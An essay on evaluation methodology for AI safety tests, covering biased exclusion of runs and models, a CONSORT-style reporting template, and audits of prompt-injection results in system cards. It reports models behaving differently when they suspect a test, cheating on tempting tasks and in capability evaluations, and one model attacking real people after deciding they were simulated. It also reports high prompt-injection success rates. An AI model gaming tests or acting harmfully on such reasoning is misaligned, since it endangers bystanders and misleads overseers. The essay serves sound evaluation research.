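Researchers who study emergent misalignment train a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and check whether it also behaves badly on unrelated questions. The training can damage the model enough that some answers are nonsense, so researchers commonly have a judge score each answer for coherence and drop those below a threshold.

Filtering out incoherent answers is sensible, because a string of random words that happens to include a threat is poor evidence of harmful intent. But the judge may rate harmful answers as less coherent because they are strange replies to ordinary questions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the judge drops 30% of the harmful answers and 10% of the others. The measured rate is then 70/880, or 8%, instead of 10%. A different training method might produce harmful answers that read more smoothly, and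 its model would then look worse even if it gave harmful answers just as often.

A stricter threshold also changes which models look coherent enough to compare. If one model loses 5% of its answers and another loses 50%, the second model's rate covers only the half of its answers that the training damaged least. The tester can check for this by repeating the comparison with a lower threshold and with no filter, and by having people read a sample of the dropped answers. If the ranking stays the same in every version, the choice of threshold matters little.

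### Transcripts in which the model mentions a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than in ordinary use, but dropping every transcript in which a model mentions that possibility would remove very different shares from different models. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, with reasoning switched on, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. Without reasoning, the figures were 12.7% and 26.5%.

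GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning, and it wrote less text when it used tools. A filter that removes transcripts mentioning a test would have kept all of GPT-5's, partly because there was less text to check. When a Claude model mentioned a test, it didn't necessarily act on the idea, and it often went on to do the task and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

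For some newer models, the filter would remove almost all transcripts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, about 40 of 1,000 transcripts would remain. Even if none of the 40 showed harmful behaviour, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful behaviour would be about 7%, and those 40 might be unusual in other ways too.

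A narrower filter could drop only the transcripts in which suspicion affected what the model did. Anthropic looks for such cases with tools that examine a model's internal activity, and another model judges whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the shares as 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Dropping these transcripts would still remove more from some models than from others, and would remove exactly the cases in which behaviour had changed. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the change makes Mythos 5.2 look better or worse.

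In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered only one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but they suggest that the gap between two models can double, from 23 points to 46, just because one of them responds to being told about a test.

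A model's suspicion that it is being tested can improve or worsen its behaviour. *The Evaluative Other*, an essay by Gravity7, contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that a model's reasoning about being tested made it act covertly less often. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a test of skill. Testers therefore can't assume that dropping transcripts that show such suspicion will correct a bias in a known direction.

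Dropping runs in which the model reasons that it is in a simulation can also discard important evidence. During an AISI test of hacking ability in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reproduced the situation in simulations. They found that the model often reasoned, as it had in the real incident, that its targets were simulated, but its justifications for this were invalid. Excluding runs with such reasoning would have removed a real attack from the results. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

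A better approach is to keep every transcript and report separate rates for those in which the model mentions testing and those in which it doesn't. Comparing the two rates doesn't show how suspicion affects behavior, because the tasks that make a model suspicious may also be more tempting. Running the same tasks with stronger and weaker signs of a test, as peralice did, separates the effect of suspicion from the effect of the task.

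### Inability mistaken for safety

A valid run can still reveal little about a model's willingness to cause harm. If an agent tries to send stolen files to an attacker but can't work out how to use the email tool, most tests record a safe result. Qwen3-Next's clumsy attempts at harmful tasks in Hindi and Telugu are an example.

A matched harmless task helps distinguish inability from restraint. It needs the same tools and about the same number of steps, but has an innocent purpose. If the harmful task is to find employees' home addresses in a company's files and email them to a stranger, the harmless one could be to find its office addresses and email them to a colleague. With 100 such pairs, two models might have these results:

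| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the harmless task | 20 | 90 |
| Completes the harmful task | 10 | 18 |
| Harmful completions as a share of harmless ones | 50% | 20% |

The weak model causes less harm at present, completing 10 harmful tasks to the strong model's 18. But it completes half as many harmful tasks as harmless ones, while the strong model completes only a fifth as many. If its developer made the weak model as capable as the strong one without changing its willingness to do harmful tasks, it would complete about 45 of them. A buyer choosing between the two models today may care most about how many harmful tasks each completes, while the weak model's developer should worry about its 50% ratio of harmful to harmless completions.

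The ratio in the last row has the same weakness as a baseline-correct filter, so a fairer comparison uses only the pairs whose harmless version both models can complete. Harmless results can also mislead, because a model that appears to finish a task by exploiting a flaw in the test has not shown that it can do the work. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The tester should count a run like this as a failure to complete the task, unless the test measures honesty, in which case the cheating is the result to report.

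The harmless version also has to stay harmless. Souly and colleagues compared the safety research tasks with general research tasks, such as improving a model's mathematics, in the same simulated company. The two Claude models refused the general tasks much less often, so the purpose of the research seems to have caused most of the refusals, more than the kind of work did. But the automated evaluator sometimes made a harmless task questionable, for instance by changing mathematics training into training a model to do students' homework for them. To fix this, the researchers removed the instructions that pushed the evaluator to look for misalignment. Refusals then fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for Opus 4.5.

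### Leaving out whole models

Many testers require a model to pass an entry check, such as following the answer format in most runs, before it appears in the results. The check can distort averages and trends if the models that fail it are unusually safe or unsafe. In this example, a tester compares two new models each year, and the first model listed for 2024 and for 2025 fails the check:

| Year | Harmful rates of the two models | Average of both | Average after the check |
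|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 60%, 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 2025 | 40%, 22% | 31% | 22% |
| 2026 | 26%, 24% | 25% | 25% |

New models became safer on average, but the published averages would make them appear more dangerous over time because the check removed the worst model in the first two years and none in the third.

A model can also be excluded because it behaves well. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* examined which internal parts of a model make it abandon a correct answer when the user merely asks whether it is sure. The study dropped this condition for Gemma-2-9B-it because it had only 12 usable examples. An example was usable only if the model gave up an answer it demonstrably knew. Gemma did so on 0.8% of the questions whose answers it knew, which implies about 1,500 such questions. The rates were 10.7% for Mistral-7B and 38.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. The three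 rates average 17%, but leaving out Gemma raises the average to 25%.

Excluding Gemma was sound, because 12 examples are too few for that kind of analysis, and the researchers published both the count and the 0.8% rate. Their explanation of how this pushback works therefore rests on the two models that gave way more often. Leaving Gemma out of a comparison of sycophancy rates would have been a mistake, because about 1,500 questions are plenty for that purpose.

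Testers sometimes decide that they can't report a result for a model. Ivanov quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which says that Apollo Research saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but that the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. That decision was defensible, but a table that omits such a model would cover only models that are less suspicious or less open about their suspicions. An entry marked "tested, no conclusion" would keep readers from assuming that those were the only models tested.

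### When exclusion is right

Dropping a run is most clearly justified when a fault, such as a failed connection, occurred before the model received its instructions. The model could not have caused the fault, so the tester can safely run the test again. If a task is broken, for instance because a file is missing, the tester should remove it for every model, including those that produced a result.

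Testers are also right to exclude runs when the quantity they are estimating concerns only some of them, as in the sandbox test of how well a model escapes once it tries. They then have to define the qualifying runs in advance and report the share that qualified.

Other decisions need some judgement, and knowing the result can influence it. A tester who has just seen a favourite model fail may look harder for a technical fault than one who has seen it pass. The person who decides whether a run is valid should therefore not know which model produced it or, where possible, whether the outcome was harmful. Every model should have the same rules for time limits and the same fixed number of repeats. If a model still gives no valid result after, say, three tries, the tester keeps the run in the count as invalid and includes it when calculating the bounds.

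## Reporting a comparison and auditing a published one

A tester can run a fair comparison and still publish too little detail for readers to check it. If a report gives only "15% for Model A and 25% for Model B", readers can't tell how many items each model faced, how many attempts the attacker had or which runs the tester excluded. Reports of clinical trials had the same problem, and many medical journals now ask researchers to follow a standard checklist.

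### CONSORT and its flow diagram

The current version of that checklist, the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, has 30 items, seven of them new, and comes with a diagram of how participants moved through the trial. *CONSORT 2025 flow diagram* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) starts with the number of people the researchers assessed and subtracts those they excluded. It then splits into one branch per treatment, showing how many people the researchers assigned to it, how many received it, how many stopped or lost contact, and how many the main analysis included. In one completed example, ISRCTN's *CONSORT 2025 Flow Diagram*, researchers assessed 76 people and excluded 16, leaving 60.

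Researchers must give reasons for the losses as well as the numbers. In the earlier example of a useless drug that seemed to work, the drug's branch would show 100 patients assigned and 80 analysed, and a reader would know to ask about the other 20. The *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist* from Hopewell and colleagues also covers why a trial ended or stopped, if relevant.

CONSORT seems to have improved the reporting of trials, though not enough. A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues compared trials in journals that did and did not endorse CONSORT. Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Journals also chose whether to endorse CONSORT, so the more careful ones may have been more likely to do so. The *CONSORT 2025 Statement*, by Hopewell and colleagues, still describes "overwhelming evidence"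 of problems with the quality of trial reports.

### A flow table for a model test

A model test can use the same structure. Suppose a tester runs a sycophancy test with a baseline-correct filter on two models:

| Stage | Count | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Questions on the planned list | 500 | 500 |
| | Removed for both models because the answer key was wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Allocation | Questions asked | 480 | 480 |
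| | No valid first answer | 10 | 0 |
| | First answer wrong, so filtered out | 230 | 80 |
| Follow-up | Pushback applied | 240 | 400 |
| | No valid reply to the pushback | 40 | 4 |
| Analysis | Questions scored | 200 | 396 |
| | Correct answer abandoned | 30 | 99 |

The flip rates are 30 of 200, or 15%, for A and 99 of 396, or 25%, for B. The table shows that A's rate covers about half as many questions as B's, and that A gave no valid reply in 40 of its 240 pushback runs. If A had given way in all 40, its rate would be 70 of 240, or 29%.

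Both models received the same 480 questions, so the tester can also publish the results for each question, which lets readers compare the models on their common subset.

### A reporting template

Guidance on reporting AI tests covers only part of such a record. The International Network's *Best Practice* leaves out red teaming, where the number of attempts matters most. The recommendations from Chouldechova, Beyer, He, Gupta and their colleagues cover the threat model, attack budget and flip rates, but not discarded runs.

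The template below combines these recommendations with the CONSORT counts. The last column gives a false conclusion a reader could draw if the entry were missing.

| Entry | What to report for each model | False conclusion if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The rate chosen before testing, and the smallest difference that matters | The tester always meant to use the rate that favours the winner |
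| Model and settings | Version, system prompt, reasoning setting and safeguards | The model itself resisted an attack that a separate filter blocked |
| Items | Numbers planned, run, filtered and scored | Both rates cover the same cases |
| Exclusions | Discarded runs and omitted models, with reasons | The lost runs were like the others, and the tester tried no other models |
| Source of attacks | Models used to develop and select them, and any training on them | A model that nobody prepared for is more robust |
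| Budget and unit | The maximum per goal, and what counts as one attempt | A model that faced more attempts is weaker |
| Stopping rule | When testing of a goal, a model and the whole comparison ends | A large difference at an early look is typical |
| Judge | Who or what decided, and its error rates on each model | A difference in the judge's errors is a difference in safety |
| Results | Success at every budget up to the maximum, with intervals | A ranking at one attempt also holds at 100, and small gaps are real |
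| Joint counts | The numbers behind any conditional rate | A model with a lower conditional rate causes less harm overall |
| Attempt-level records | One line per attempt, with its goal and outcome | The other entries are correct, although nobody outside can check them |

Confidence intervals should be based on the number of goals. If attacks succeed on 40% of 200 goals, with 100 attempts at each, the 95% interval extends about 7 points either way. Treating the 20,000 attempts as independent would give an interval of less than 1 point either way, which is far too narrow because attempts at the same goal tend to have similar outcomes.

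### Auditing the results for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests and risks, is a good test of the template because it is more detailed than most system cards and reports a large difference between models. An attacker had a 2.0% chance of a successful prompt injection against Opus 5 within 15 attempts, compared with 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

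The rates come from the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with government institutes and model developers. It follows the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, but has 28 new scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its graphical interface. Participants looked for attacks on leading models, and the benchmark uses 1,130 of these attacks that transferred well between models.

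| Entry | Mark | What the card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Given | The chance that an attacker finds a successful attack within k attempts |
| Model and settings | Unclear | Extended thinking for all models; no extra safeguards for Claude; public endpoints for rivals, which may include safeguards |
| Items | Unclear | Totals of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, but no counts for each model |
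| Exclusions | Missing | No count of failed or discarded runs |
| Source of attacks | Unclear | A public competition and selection for transferability; Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only target named |
| Budget and unit | Unclear | Budgets of 1, 10 and 15, without a statement of whether the attempts are different attacks or repeats |
| Stopping rule | Missing | Nothing on whether every model faced every attack |
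| Judge | Missing | No description for this benchmark |
| Results | Unclear | Rates at three budgets, with no intervals in the text |
| Joint counts | Missing | No numbers of successful attacks |
| Attempt-level records | Missing | None |

Some of these gaps matter more than others. The uncertainty about safeguards makes Anthropic's claim somewhat stronger, since Claude had no extra protection and the other models may have had some. The uncertainty about what counts as an attempt affects what "2.0% within 15 attempts" means, but probably not the ranking, as long as the same definition applied to every model.

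The source of the attacks matters more. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are not directly comparable because the model was in the competition. This implies that the other models in the chart were not, but their predecessors may have been. If participants mostly attacked earlier GPT models, Sol may have inherited some of their weaknesses. Anthropic also says the environments in its separate browser test were never seen during training, but it does not say this about the IPI attacks.

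Readers are likely to see the rates without these qualifications. A week after the release, Schneier on Security reproduced the paragraph of results, but not the sentences about how the attacks were chosen or which models might have had safeguards. A developer can reduce this problem by putting the most important conditions in the same paragraph as the rates.

### What changed in the newer card

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, 2026, uses a larger version of the benchmark. The July rate for Claude Fable 5 in the table comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

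| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 28 | 37 |
| Attacks | 1,130 | 1,804 |
| Opus 5, success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5, success within 15 attempts | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Most robust rival | Muse Spark, 16.5% | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 9.2% |

The Claude models are still ahead, and Fable 5.1 has the lowest rate, at 1.0%. But Opus 5's rate has more than doubled. The best rival's rate was eight times as high as Opus 5's in July and about twice as high in September, although the best rival in September was a different model.

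New scenarios could explain the increase. If the overall rate is a plain average over scenarios and Opus 5 still scored 2.0% on the original 28, it must have averaged about 13.5% on the nine new ones. The increase could also come from a change in what was tested as "Opus 5". Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave on its blocking classifiers, programs that detect risky requests and can pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8, which had a rate of 5.5% in July.

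A separate coding test suggests that these fallbacks can greatly change the measured attack success rate. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The success rate per attempt against Opus 5 with thinking rose from 0.56% in the July card to 2.68% in the September card, where the older model answered 57% of the requests that got a valid response. Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks, and its rate stayed at about 0.3%.

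Anthropic argues that fallbacks do not reduce robustness on the IPI benchmark. For Fable 5.1, one attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that fell back to an older model, and four succeeded in the 5,471 runs that did not. But about half of the coding runs fell back, compared with less than a tenth of the others, and most successful attacks were in computer-use scenarios. The runs that fell back were therefore mostly coding runs, a safer kind of scenario, which could hide a weakness in the older model. Separate counts for each kind of scenario would make the comparison fairer.

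Publishing even these few counts is a big improvement on the July card. Readers can now see that five attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.02% to 0.16% per run, or a 0.3% to 2.4% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. Fable 5.1 therefore probably did better than Opus 5 on this set, but its rate is quite uncertain.

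A flow table would also clear up discrepancies in the figures. Four runs of each of the 1,804 attacks would make 7,216 runs, so 92 may be missing, or the test may have had a different design. For Fable 5, Anthropic gives success rates of 1.13% when the older model answered and 1.43% when Fable 5 did. No weighted average of those two rates can equal the 0.6% it reports for a single attempt. The 0.6% might be an average over runs and the other two rates averages over scenarios, or the reverse. Both methods would be legitimate, but readers need to know which one each figure uses.

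The September card also corrects an error in the settings. Gray Swan found that runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. In the computer-use test, Shade's success rate per attempt against Opus 5 "without thinking" rose from 0.39% to 3.57%, though the new figure also includes fallbacks. The error does not affect the IPI results, because every model in that benchmark used extended thinking.

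In the most important new result, a stronger version of Shade succeeded on 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 with thinking and no probes to detect injections, and at least once in all 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded on 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5. On the July benchmark, Opus 5 had looked safer than Sonnet 5 (2.0% against 5.9% within 15 attempts). The stronger attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios, which Anthropic calls a highly permissive threat model. Some of Opus 5's failures may belong to the fallback model, but Anthropic confirms that attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a model would fare against a determined attacker. The test included no models from other developers, so it doesn't show whether they would do better or worse.

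Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt-injection test in the card.

### What other developers disclose

Anthropic publishes an unusual amount of detail about prompt injection. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that the Opus 4.6 system card broke down attack success rates by environment, number of attempts and safeguards. In a later article about Opus 4.8, VentureBeat said that other developers did not provide a breakdown by environment.

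OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 are averages over its test environments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports rates for three versions of the model, which rank in the opposite order on the benchmark in Anthropic's July card:

| Model | OpenAI's tests, success per attempt | IPI benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
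| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Both sets of results could be accurate, since the attacks and environments differ and models can change places between one attempt and 15. OpenAI's three averages are also less than a point apart, so their order could be noise. Without the number of attempts behind each average, a reader can't tell. (Sol's single-attempt rate on the IPI benchmark was 3.1%, fairly close to OpenAI's 3.77%.)

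The rates for Google's Gemini models in Anthropic's cards come from the IPI benchmark, not from Google's own tests. Readers can use them to compare models on one set of attacks, but they don't show how Google measures the problem or what its products add to the model's defences.

More disclosure can make a developer look worse. Anthropic's cards disclose a mislabelled test, an older model that lets attacks through and an attacker that nearly always succeeds, whereas a developer that publishes only a single average gives critics little to find. Long cards can also be unclear. After auditing Anthropic's later card for Mythos 5.2, cheema concluded that confusing wording and incomplete results left it unclear how often the model recognised a test. When comparing developers, readers should count missing information against a claim, but they shouldn't treat one developer's disclosed faults as proof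 that its rivals have fewer.

### The costs of a full report

Many entries in the template take almost no effort to fill in, because the tester already has the information. For example, Anthropic or Gray Swan must know how many runs the July comparison included and how many attacks succeeded. Measuring the judge's errors on each model takes some human work, and completing the curve at larger budgets takes more runs.

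Extra runs can be expensive. The September benchmark used about 7,100 runs for Fable 5.1 alone, and halving the uncertainty from the model's random variation would take about 28,500. The extra runs would not reduce the uncertainty from having only 37 scenarios, so a tester with money to spend should usually write new scenarios first.

Publishing the attacks themselves would be more harmful. Criminals could reuse them, and developers could train on them, which would make the benchmark useless for later comparisons. But readers rarely need the text of an attack. A record could contain only these fields:

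- a code for the scenario and another for the attack
- the model on which the attack was developed
- the tested model and its settings, including which model actually answered
- the attempt number and the outcome
- the reason, if the tester discarded the run

With 1,804 attacks and four runs of each, this would be a table of about 7,200 lines per model. Readers could use it to recalculate the success curve, give each scenario equal weight, leave out attacks developed on a particular model and compare fallbacks within coding scenarios. An attacker would learn that a coded attack works on a model, which is of little use without the attack's text.

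Even these records may reveal too much if a scenario has a recognisable weakness, or if the results belong to several companies. Anthropic says it can't fully describe two incidents that outside partners observed during testing of its September models, because it would need their approval. A government institute could hold the complete records and publish the counts. The UK and US institutes helped build the IPI benchmark, so this wouldn't be an entirely new arrangement.

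Another limit is that Anthropic requires its blocking classifiers to stay on during outside testing, so testers can measure the service that customers use but not always the model underneath. Anthropic introduced the rule as a security measure for more capable models, and it may well be worth the loss of information. A report on such a test should present the result as a rate for the model and its classifiers together.

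### What an incomplete report still supports

A reader can ask how bad a missing entry would have to be to reverse the ranking. On a single attempt, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against Sol. Lost runs could explain this gap only if about 3% of Opus 5's runs were missing and all of them were successful attacks. Judge errors could explain it only if the judge missed about 15 of every 16 successes against Opus 5 while catching them all against Sol. Neither seems likely, so it's reasonable to conclude that Opus 5 resisted this set of attacks much better than Sol did.

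The size of the advantage is less certain. Sol's rate was ten times Opus 5's within 15 attempts and about 15 times Opus 5's on one attempt, and rounding alone could put the second ratio anywhere from 12 to 21. "Ten times as likely to be successfully attacked" therefore describes only the 15-attempt budget and the set of attacks tested.

The missing entries make smaller differences unreliable. Mythos 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5. If these are plain averages over 28 scenarios, a rate about 17 percentage points higher in a single scenario would produce the whole gap. The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% and GPT-5.5 at 20.8%, which Anthropic sensibly calls comparable.

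A report of no failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate if it includes the number of independent cases. In the July browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. If the scenarios were a random sample, the 95% upper limit would be attacks succeeding in about 2.3% of similar scenarios. The Decoder points out that the absence of successful attacks depends on Auto Mode, which scans incoming text and blocks dangerous actions. Without those safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 with thinking succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios.
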